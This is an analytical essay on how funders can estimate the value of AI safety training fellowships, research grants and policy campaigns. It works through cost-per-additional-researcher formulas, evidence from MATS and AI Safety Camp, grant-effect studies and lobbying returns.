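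### Salary, cost of supply and value

A researcher's salary depends on what other employers offer and what a nonprofit can afford, so it is a poor guide to how much the research reduces risk. The cost of supply is what a funder must spend to add one researcher the field would otherwise lack. If a fellowship place costs $25,000 and one place in ten adds such a researcher, the cost of supply is $250,000.

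The value to a funder is what it would cost to reduce risk by the same amount through other grants. When the funder also has to pay the researcher later, the most it should spend on adding that person is

value of the career − cost of employing the researcher

Suppose a researcher's career is worth as much as $2 million in other grants, and employing the researcher costs $1.5 million. The funder can then spend up to $500,000 on finding and training the person, so the fellowship is a good buy at $250,000 per extra researcher. If only one fellowship place in 40 produced an extra researcher, that cost would be $1 million, and the funder should put the money elsewhere.

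Higher pay can reverse the decision even if the research stays the same. If competition raised the cost of employing the researcher to $1.9 million, the limit would fall to $100,000 and the fellowship would no longer be worthwhile. If an AI company paid the salary instead, the donor could spend up to the full $2 million, but the company would decide what the researcher worked on.

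## What training programs produce and cost

A funder can look up what a fellowship place costs, but the cost of an additional researcher also depends on how many fellows would have become researchers anyway. If c is the cost per participant, p₁ is the probability that a participant enters the field and stays, and p₀ is the probability that the same person would have done so without the program, then:

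cost per additional researcher = c / (p₁ − p₀)

Programs often publish c and something close to p₁. Hardly anyone has tried to measure p₀.

### From application to career

MATS has published more about its fellows than any other program. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, of whom 1,991 passed a first screening. MATS then used application scores to narrow these to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126 people, or 5.7 percent of applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Four years earlier it had accepted a third of applicants. Program budgets don't include applicants' time, but if applicants spent an average of ten hours each, the round took them about 11 working years in total.

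Fellows then do research under a mentor for about three months, and many continue after that. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that around 70 percent of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Fellows on extensions are doing safety research but haven't yet found an employer who will pay for it.

MATS found that 61 percent of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, 22 percent were pursuing a PhD and 17 percent had no job. Only 6 percent had jobs at technical safety organisations. Independent researchers usually live on grants, so a training program can count someone as a success while another donor has to keep funding that person's work.

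Much less is known about how long people stay in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* assembled a dataset of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, and suggests that someone could use it to find what share were still there after one, two or three years.

### The cost of a place

When raising money for MATS's 2026 programs, Ryan Kidd told donors that each additional fellow costs $40,800. This is a marginal cost, so it includes little of what MATS spends on staff and selection. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, or roughly $104,000 for each of the 200 fellows it supports in a year, though some of that money may have been for later growth. This average is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the whole program going, but not for deciding whether to fund ten more places.

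The marginal cost has probably risen since. In summer 2026 a fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power. MATS offers $6,400 a month for the 12-week winter 2027 program, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing power on technical tracks, for a total of about $62,000 at most. If everything else still costs the $13,800 implied by the earlier figures, an additional technical fellow could cost up to $75,000. Some of this pays for research as well as training, so a funder should also count the value of the research results.

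Suppose 80 percent of a program's fellows enter the field and stay, but 60 percent of all fellows would have done so without the program. Out of 100 fellows, 80 become researchers, 20 of them because of the program. Training 100 fellows at $40,800 each costs $4.08 million, or $204,000 per additional researcher. Dividing by all 80 researchers would give $51,000, a quarter of the true cost.

| Would have entered and stayed anyway | Cost per additional researcher at $40,800 a place | At $75,000 a place |
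|---|---|---|
| 20% | $68,000 | $125,000 |
| 40% | $102,000 | $188,000 |
| 60% | $204,000 | $375,000 |
| 75% | $816,000 | $1,500,000 |

The 60 percent figure is invented, and small errors in it change the cost more as it approaches 80 percent. Going from 60 to 65 percent raises the cost from $204,000 to $272,000, while going from 70 to 75 percent doubles it.

The formula leaves out the benefit of people starting sooner because of the program when they would have entered the field anyway. If these 60 fellows each start six months earlier, the field gains 30 years of work. The 20 additional researchers contribute about 90 years if each works for ten years and that work is discounted at 20 percent a year. Earlier starts would then add a third to the program's value, so a funder who counts only additional researchers will underrate a program that mostly helps people start sooner.

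### Why placement rates overstate the effect

Eighty percent of MATS's pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety, but MATS chose its participants partly because they seemed likely to succeed. In its selection data, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind of reference. People who can get such a reference are often already somewhat established in the field.

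Missing answers are another problem. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs and heard from 72, or 46 percent. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or AI control and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent. The true share would be 36 percent if none of the nonrespondents were doing such work and 90 percent if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. For this reason, in its analysis of a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound.

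The 2024 survey also covered what would have happened without MATS, mainly to respondents' publications. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and a fellow who would have written a different paper could truthfully choose either answer. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

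Founders, who make up about 10 percent of alumni, gave more informative answers. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. At a discount rate of 20 percent, work done a year later is worth a fifth less, so MATS would deserve credit for about a fifth of Timaeus's value. If the respondent is right about Apollo, MATS was necessary for all of Apollo's value, though others who helped to start it may have been necessary too.

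In the later survey, MATS asked how the program had helped. Thirty-two people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make someone a better researcher wherever they end up. But a stronger résumé may only move a fellow ahead of another applicant for the same job, which gains the field little unless it also helps the employer make a better choice.

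### The AI Safety Camp estimate

Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀ directly. The camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps and found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Eight of the 21, or 7.9 percent of all 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

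A survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17 percent of those who answered, but only 1.6 percent of the 249 people surveyed if it was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence, and considered budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 for a camp of 100 people:

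| Budget for 100 people | 10% become researchers because of the camp | 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The $30,000 in this table is the figure behind Holton's estimate of about 75 QARYs per $1 million.

With only eight people, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent, which at the larger budget is $73,000 down to $20,000 per researcher. There was also no comparison group, and some of the eight may already have been about to enter the field when they applied. On the other hand, the method misses anyone who became a safety engineer or manager without publishing. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose two directors, one of them Yagudin, are camp alumni. Holton and Yagudin disclosed this and say that Holton investigated independently.

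Even so, I think the estimate of $30,000 per additional researcher is a better guide for a funder than a placement rate, because it is meant to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. The camp also looks far cheaper than MATS by this measure. MATS costs $40,800 a place, so it couldn't match that figure even if every fellow became a researcher because of the program.

A camp participant usually needs more training before getting a job. One alumnus described spending four months on a camp project while taking an online course, then attending two MATS programs, then doing grant-funded independent research. The camp, the course and MATS could each count this person as a success while including only its own costs. A funder who pays for every stage should add up the costs and count the researcher once.

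### Other programs

ARENA teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical safety jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a grant of about $1.04 million from Open Philanthropy to ARENA in January 2025. To match $30,000 per additional researcher, that grant would have to produce about 35 people who would not otherwise have entered the field. BlueDot Impact's $25.6 million would have to produce about 850 over three years, almost as many as the total number of its past participants who now work full time in AI safety. BlueDot could still be a good use of money if each additional researcher cost several times $30,000.

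AI companies also run fellowships. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that over 80 percent of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40 percent joined Anthropic full time. When the employer runs the program, the placement rate depends heavily on how many people it wants to hire. The fellowship may replace ordinary recruitment, and Anthropic might have found some of the same people without it. A program like this appeals to donors mainly because the company pays for both the training and the job.

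### Designs that would measure the effect

The most reliable way to estimate p₀ is a lottery. MATS could offer most of its places to the applicants mentors rank highest, then fill the last 40 places by drawing lots among the next 80 candidates. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so after a year it would have 120 winners and 120 losers who were similar when they applied. It would need to find out what all of them were doing two years later, including winners who turned down the place and losers who went elsewhere.

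If 80 percent of the lottery winners and 60 percent of the losers were in the field, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 9 to 31 percentage points. At $40,800 a place, an additional researcher would cost between $130,000 and $450,000. This range is wide, but it would exclude both the $51,000 that a placement rate implies and the $816,000 in the table above. The lottery would also cover the applicants who matter to a donor, because a donor who pays for extra places adds people close to the admission line, not at the top of the cohort.

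Some applicants who lost the lottery would apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about 26 percent of those who applied for summer 2026, who had applied before. Other losers would join a different fellowship. The lottery would therefore measure how much a MATS place adds to the next best option. The donor needs to know this, and the measure is the right one provided that a loser who gets into another program doesn't push someone else out. The lottery also can't detect when a winner takes a job that a loser would otherwise have got. That would look like an effect of the program, although the number of researchers in the field would be the same.

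Programs that won't use a lottery can compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off, provided that passing it makes admission much more likely. MATS mentors almost never choose the lowest scorers in the final round, so a comparison at the cut-off for reaching that round would find no effect even if the fellowship were excellent.

The waiting list is more useful. For each mentor, MATS could compare the last person offered a place with the first one left on the list, then pool the results over several cohorts. This would probably still overstate the effect somewhat, because the mentor may have had good reasons for their preference. MATS could get some idea of how much by checking whether the two groups had similar publications and experience when they applied. It already has the names of the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list, and contacting them would cost almost nothing compared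 with a single fellowship place.

### More fellows than jobs

Research fellowships will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and governance and policy fellowships will probably produce several hundred. At the growth rates McAleese found, the whole field would add fewer than 300 jobs that year. If 80 percent of 2,000 fellows entered the field and stayed, they would add 1,600 people, more than McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025. McAleese's count may miss many jobs at AI companies, and some fellows attend more than one program or return to a degree. Even so, the average fellowship is very unlikely to be placing people at the rate MATS reports.

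Many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. This can happen if programs set high standards that few applicants meet. Donating to add places would not help a program that already has empty ones. Money for better selection might help, since reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each and probably reject some people who would have done well.

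Employers set a high bar partly because they lack senior people able to supervise others, a shortage described by the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025. An organisation without spare supervisors can't develop junior researchers, even when it has money for their salaries, so it hires people who can already work independently. Employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, because a bad hire would take up supervisors' time that they can't spare.

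Some interviewees said three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. A funder could meet both requests by paying for separate programs, with short trials to find promising people and longer placements for those whose independence is still in doubt.

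AI agents may make the shortage of supervisors worse. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an agent has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans to fall within two to five years. The interviews covered few governance organisations and produced impressions, not statistics. MATS had published similar findings in 2024, but a reader who asked how well those had held up was told that nobody had formally checked. Still, a shortage of supervisors would also explain why so few of the 2024 extension fellows had jobs at safety organisations.

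### Training mentors, managers and generalists

MATS has plenty of people who want to mentor. It accepted 27 percent of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from 100 percent in summer 2022. Some of those it rejected were presumably not good enough, but the more serious shortage seems to be of people to supervise graduates in jobs after the fellowship. Another research lead could therefore reduce the number of graduates waiting for such jobs, which another fellowship place increases. Kidd said MATS wanted to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which suits this problem better than expanding its summer program.

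Research managers are another way to get more done with existing senior researchers. They help researchers plan projects and remove obstacles, and they don't need to be exceptional researchers themselves. In a survey after its winter 2023–24 program, MATS found that the median mentor got 10 percent more done because of research management and valued it at $3,000. If one manager supported ten mentors in each of three cohorts a year, that would be worth $90,000 a year to the mentors. This may not cover a manager's full cost, so whether hiring one is worthwhile also depends on how much the fellows gain.

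There is also a case for training fewer researchers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programs are aimed at researchers, despite broad agreement that research isn't the field's most neglected career. Organisations say they struggle to find heads of operations, program managers and people who can run fellowships. These jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. Newcomers usually gain experience through research fellowships, which tend to reject people without a research background. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who build the field.

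A good head of operations might let an organisation hire several researchers it couldn't otherwise manage. The evidence is mostly interviews and anecdotes, and an organisation that can't fill a post may be asking too much of candidates or paying too little. Before paying for a new training program, a funder could ask a few grantees which post has been open longest, what salary they offered, and how many researchers they would hire if they filled it.

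## What research grants buy

Much of the money in research grants goes to people who would have done research anyway, so what a funder needs to know is

cost per added research year = grant / (research years with the grant − research years without it)

with the years adjusted for quality and topic. The years without the grant depend on what the grant changes.

### Four things a grant can change

A small stipend can decide whether someone works on alignment at all. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years specialised in grants to individuals, once published a fictionalised list of its borderline cases that included a six-month stipend for an independent safety researcher. If such a stipend costs $40,000 and the researcher had an even chance of finding other alignment work, the grant adds three months of research on average, or $160,000 per added year.

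A grant to a professor usually changes what they study. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have a grant from the Alignment Project, a UK-led program, to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. They would have done other economics research without it, so the funder gains only the difference in relevance to safety between the two topics. A $400,000 grant that redirects two years of work costs $200,000 per added year of safety research if the old topic had no relevance to safety, and $400,000 if it was half as relevant as the new one.

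Other grants help existing researchers get more done. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the AI company's training service, for safety work on models that anyone can download. If a $50,000 grant lets two researchers each do 25 percent more in a year, it adds half a research year, at a cost of $100,000 per research year.

Lastly, a grant may create an organisation that would not otherwise exist. Say a new group has five staff and costs $1 million a year, and four of the five would have worked on alignment elsewhere. If working together makes those four 25 percent more productive, the group adds two research years annually, one from the fifth person and a quarter from each of the others. Each added research year then costs $500,000, compared with the $200,000 a funder would get by dividing the budget by the number of staff.

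These amounts are all invented, and different assumptions would change the ranking. An application's budget shows what the grant would cost but not how much research it would add, so a grantmaker has to ask what the applicant would do without the grant.

### What happens to people who miss out

The NIH funds applications in order of reviewers' scores until the money runs out, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff are similar. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared these applicants in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), using applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent.

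Their explanation is that the rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, $1.7 million per paper overstates the real cost, because an applicant who wins a grant leaves other funders' money for somebody else. The result is evidence that a funder changes little by picking one good applicant over another, but it is much weaker evidence about what science would lose if the whole budget disappeared.

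Grants to beginners can also fail to increase research output. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won a grant with those who applied and lost, and found no extra gain in articles or citations among the winners. Pooling the Russian data with similar studies from four other countries produced a small effect, but the paper attributes it to prolific young scientists maturing, which they would have done without a grant.

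The people a lab employs fare worse. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payments to tax and earnings records and followed staff in labs that depended on a single NIH grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. About half of those who lost employment this way seem to have left permanently. So a senior scientist may replace a lost grant within the year and publish as many papers as before, but still lose a postdoc.

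Both findings probably apply to alignment, but to different people. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, a departing manager recalls that few others funded AI safety in 2017, whereas several funders now run large programs for research and career changes. An established researcher rejected by one funder can therefore apply to another. Newcomers have fewer options and less time. EA Funds, which runs the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, warns that applicants who can't get money soon enough may choose a PhD or a safer job. For them, a quick decision or a two-month bridge between grants could save more research than a larger grant that arrives late.

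Secure funding also frees up time. In the economic model of *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), more guaranteed funding leads researchers to spend less time raising money and about 25 percent more on research in total. This result comes from a model rather than from observation, but an alignment researcher who lives on six-month stipends presumably loses a lot of time to applications.

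### Effects outside the grantee's own work

Counting a grantee's papers misses what other people do with them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured how NIH money affects patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. They divided NIH research into areas, each a combination of a disease and a scientific approach, and looked at applications close to the funding cutoff. If ten applications in an area are that close, about five should win, so an area where seven win gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

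Research areas that received funding windfalls later produced more patents. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 additional company patents, or one for every two to three grants. The count includes related patents that don't cite NIH work, so the total would not have risen if public money had only displaced company research. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, which earlier studies missed because they looked only within the same disease.

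The 2.7 figure does not transfer to alignment, because companies can adopt an alignment method without patenting it. The spillovers are more relevant. For example, interpretability work might turn out to be useful mainly for AI control, and a funder who checks only whether interpretability advanced would undervalue it.

A small cutoff comparison is also possible for grants. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In two years, the institute could check how many of the 41 rejected finalists did the research anyway. With groups this small, the difference between funded and rejected finalists would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and it would probably overstate the grants' effect, as with MATS's waiting list.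 Even so, if 35 of the 41 had gone ahead with other money, the institute would learn that its grants changed little.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

More money does not obviously produce better research. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* finds that NIH-funded labs publish more when they have more money, but that the average citation impact of their papers hardly changes. The terms of a grant may matter more than its size.

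*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding leading life scientists. The typical NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, reviewed them leniently the first time, and funded them for two more years if it ended their appointment.

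HHMI picks exceptional scientists, so the comparison group was NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighted to resemble the HHMI investigators before their appointment. The HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than this group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The share of their papers that reached the top 1 percent was therefore about 40 percent higher (1.96/1.39). They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests that they took more risks and were not simply rising stars.

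The study can't fully separate the effect of HHMI's patience from the effects of the money, prestige and good colleagues it also provides. Researchers can also take risks on ordinary grants. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application. He spent most of the grant on that project, and it led to a Nobel Prize. But he thought he would have lost his funding if he hadn't had strong results by the renewal date.

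Alignment researchers also have to choose between safe and ambitious projects, so the HHMI result is relevant to those who already have a track record, but it is not evidence for giving beginners five years of funding. Five years may also be too long for a funder who expects powerful AI soon, since an appointment made now would run until the end of 2031. Such a funder could keep the most transferable features by paying for two years, leaving the topic open, and promising six months of support if the grant is not renewed.

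### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a subject it has chosen. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, Myers used data on such calls from 2002 to 2009 and compared their goals with each applicant's earlier work. If scientists apply for distant topics only when a lot of money is available, their applications show how much they need to make switching worthwhile.

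Getting scientists to change their research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an abstract of the 2018 working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version's abstract gives no dollar figure but describes the switching costs as large. It adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the expense.

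A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, samples and staff. A machine learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code, so getting one to switch to alignment should cost less. Coefficient Giving's experience fits this. It said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do useful work, and its 2025 call for technical safety research invited people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. The Alignment Project has also attracted physicists and mathematicians.

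Larger moves may still be expensive. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute where the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That grant would have to add 50 years of relevant work to match the $200,000 per added year for the professor in the earlier example.

Researchers can switch to alignment easily, but they can relabel their existing work even more easily. An optimisation theorist can add a paragraph about alignment to an existing plan, win a grant, and do the same research as before. Coefficient Giving reduced this risk in its call by listing 21 research areas, marking its favourites, and saying which areas would face a higher bar. But it admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, and it set the higher bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", among others. A narrow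 call makes relabelling harder, but it also makes the funder less likely to hear ideas it hasn't thought of.

### What a year of work costs now

Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million through that call, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million that could pay for anything from model access to a new organisation. Dividing the total by the number of people it supported would mix all four kinds of change in one figure. The Alignment Project has raised £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Its first 60 grants therefore average at most £450,000, and probably much less, because there will be further rounds.

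Small grants are easier to price. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000 each. One later grant of $99,330 covered 1.25 full-time staff for a year, or about $79,000 per person. Those staff maintained websites and other shared infrastructure, so the figure is a guide to the cost of modest salaries but not of research with large computing bills.

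Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund gave away just under $35 million in its whole existence, in more than 820 grants. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years. The announcement gives no end date for the grant, so the cost per staff-year depends on how long the money lasts. The table assumes that Resolution starts with 15 people, grows steadily for two years and then stays the same size.

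| Money lasts | 40 staff, base grant only | 80 staff, full grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.0 million | $1.7 million |
| 3 years | $1.1 million | $0.9 million |
| 4 years | $0.8 million | $0.6 million |

Even the lowest figure is about eight times the $79,000 of the small grant. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms, and it expects most of its impact to come from automated research, which requires a lot of computing. If pay and overheads were $500,000 per person a year, the 175 staff-years in the three-year case with 80 staff would cost $87.5 million, leaving 45 percent of the grant, mostly for computing. The base also includes a small budget for grants to others. Some of the staff will be engineers and operations people, so a researcher-year costs more than the table shows.

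An added research year costs even more, because some of the staff would have worked on alignment anyway. Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute's alignment team. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists five members, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who have worked on alignment theory for years. If three quarters of the 175 staff-years would have gone to alignment anyway, each added year costs about $3.7 million. If the people who would have worked on alignment anyway also get 50 percent more done at Resolution than they would have elsewhere, the cost drops to about $1.5 million.

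So the grant is a poor way to add people to the field, and has to be justified by making researchers more productive. Resolution argues that researchers with complementary ideas will make faster progress in one building than by exchanging results every six months, and that a large organisation can afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models. These arguments are reasonable, and a funder can check some of them within two years, for example by asking whether Resolution has access to models that smaller groups could not get.

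Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new groups. The last $52 million is conditional on hiring, which protects Coefficient Giving if Resolution can't find staff, but a researcher hired away from another safety group counts as much toward the condition as one hired from outside the field. Counting only people new to alignment would be closer to what a funder wants, though it might keep Resolution from hiring the best person for a job.

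### Judging a grant afterwards

The most direct sign of a research grant's success is that an AI developer uses the result. Resolution says that no existing nonprofit in its own area, alignment theory, has yet changed how companies train their largest models.

However, the use of research is hard to trace. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that a little over 8 percent of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, but this figure excludes companies that read a paper and built on it. A later study described by the Good Science Project examined 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. Only 40 had patents that pointed directly to NIH funding, and 14 of these relied on a grant that scored so poorly that the NIH would probably have rejected it if its budget had been 40 percent smaller. An alignment funder who looked only at its highest-rated grants could miss a similar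 share of the successes.

Companies also adopt methods for commercial reasons. Resolution calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, today's primary alignment technique. RLHF also made language models much better products, which probably attracted investment that sped up AI development. RLHF would score extremely well on any measure of use, but people would still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

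A funder can test part of this. Thinking Machines suggests training a model on defensive cybersecurity skills and then measuring how much the training also helps attackers. A grantee with a new alignment method could report how much it reduces deception and improves the model's performance on ordinary paid work. That would show which methods have a large commercial side effect, but not how much sooner anyone builds the next model as a result. Resolution plans to publish openly after checking results for dangerous uses, so counting papers or adoptions would give it no credit for a result it was right to withhold.

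Replication has become cheaper now that agents can rerun experiments, and it catches results that were due to luck or error. But it doesn't measure importance, so a funder who rewarded it heavily would get many solid findings about small questions. A failed replication is also ambiguous when models change every few months, because the original result may have been wrong or may have been true of a model that nobody uses any more.

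Panels of experts can weigh importance, but they disagree. When a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund circulated notes on independent researchers' work with sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a model, a senior figure in the field objected strongly, arguing that similar work at Anthropic was far more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on. The manager found the argument plausible but lacked the expertise to settle it. Both teams had published at around the same time. If either result would have appeared without the other, each grant or salary brought the discovery forward by a few months at most, however good the paper was, and a panel grading papers could easily overlook this.

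Panels would also be more useful if they could compare results with what the funder expected. A Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed in 2023 that the fund's staff made explicit estimates for only 5 to 20 percent of grants. For the rest, a reviewer can judge the quality of the work but can't compare it with the fund's expectations.

Finally, a fund's good record may not predict the quality of its next grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose to close it instead of passing on its name, because they thought its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can likewise decided, in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, that its evaluation of the old fund could not be used to assess the new one. A donor who trusted the old managers would do better to follow them. Some of them planned to keep making grants part time through Lightcone Commons, which expected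 to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

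## How to estimate the value of policy work

A campaign for a law produces no research years, so a funder has to estimate its effect on risk directly. The basic estimate is

value = Δp × r × L − H

Here Δp is how much the campaign changes the probability that a government adopts the policy, r is how much the policy reduces risk each year it is enforced, L is the number of years the policy lasts, and H is the expected harm from a backlash or a badly designed rule.

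Suppose a donor gives $2 million to a campaign for a law that requires independent safety tests before a company releases its most capable models. That is the top of the usual range in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a $10 million call for work on what countries other than the US and China can do. The other numbers are invented. The campaign raises the law's chances from 20 to 22 percent. Once enforced, the law averts 50 microdooms a year and lasts four years. There is also a 5 percent chance that the campaign provokes opponents into passing a weak federal law that overrides state rules and adds 20 microdooms of risk. The value is then

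0.02 × 50 × 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 3 microdooms

or about $670,000 per microdoom. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case | Value in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.05 points | 10 points | −0.9 to 19 |
| Microdooms averted per year | 10 | 200 | −0.2 to 15 |
| Years the law lasts | 2 | 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Expected harm | 3 | 0 | 1 to 4 |

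The change in probability has the largest effect on the estimate, and its range is realistic, since the precedents below differ by about as much. The harm matters more than it appears to in the last row, because it is subtracted from the total and can make the result negative. In this example, a campaign that raises the law's chances by less than half a percentage point does more harm than good, unless it is also too small to provoke anyone.

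If the law would have passed two years later anyway, the campaign gets credit only for those two years.

### Why credit is harder to assign than in research

A paper lists its authors and other researchers can rerun its experiments, but nobody can rerun a vote to test whether a campaign changed the result. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compares two American campaigns that used similar methods and had ample money. The campaign for health care reform ended in a law in 2010, while the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions never got its bill to the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck.

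After a law passes, many groups claim to have been decisive, and several may be right in the sense that the law would have failed without them. As with two funders of one project, the credit they claim can then add up to more than the value of the whole law. Opportunities to change policy are also rare and hard to predict. A cause can make little progress for decades and then advance within months, so a group that looks idle may be preparing for the next opportunity.

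Policy work can become less effective as other people respond to it. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. An early success can alert opponents, or convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. A technical safeguard, by contrast, doesn't stop working because an industry group dislikes it, although a misaligned model might learn to evade it.

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to spread their money across several efforts, judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and evaluate organisations rather than individual campaigns. A good organisation notices when politics changes, drops tactics that have stopped working, and has the trust of decision-makers. Grantmakers can learn some of this by reading an organisation's work and asking others in the field, though those people may judge it too harshly if they compete with it for funding or too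 kindly if they are friends.

This seems better than counting meetings or press mentions, but it has two weaknesses for AI safety. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years can't wait a decade to see whether an organisation was effective. And in a field where people know each other, reputation can reflect friendship as much as influence. A funder could reduce the second problem by asking grantees to write down, before each vote, how likely the bill is to pass with and without their work. The funder can check the "with" forecasts against results, and a group that forecasts poorly probably overestimates how well it understands politics.

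### What energy companies got for their lobbying

The best numbers on Δp come from *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015). Kang used the wording of bills to track 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007 and 2008, even when a policy moved from one bill to another. Congress enacted 45 of them, or 8.4 percent. Companies must report their total lobbying spending but not what they spend on each policy, so Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend on each policy based on what it is worth to them.

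Lobbying changed a policy's chances by only 0.054 percentage points on average, but the lobbying coalitions earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to them. The model assumes the coalitions spend their money sensibly, so these returns aren't independent proof that lobbying pays.

The figures below show the largest effect that a single coalition could have if nobody else lobbied.

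| Spending | Gain from supporting a policy | Reduction from opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
| $3 million | 0.05 points | 1.19 points |

Spending 3,000 times as much on supporting a policy has only ten times the effect. A policy would have to be worth about $390 million to justify the first $66,000 of support, but $6 billion to justify $3 million. If AI policy works similarly, the first few advocates on an issue are worth far more than the next few dozen.

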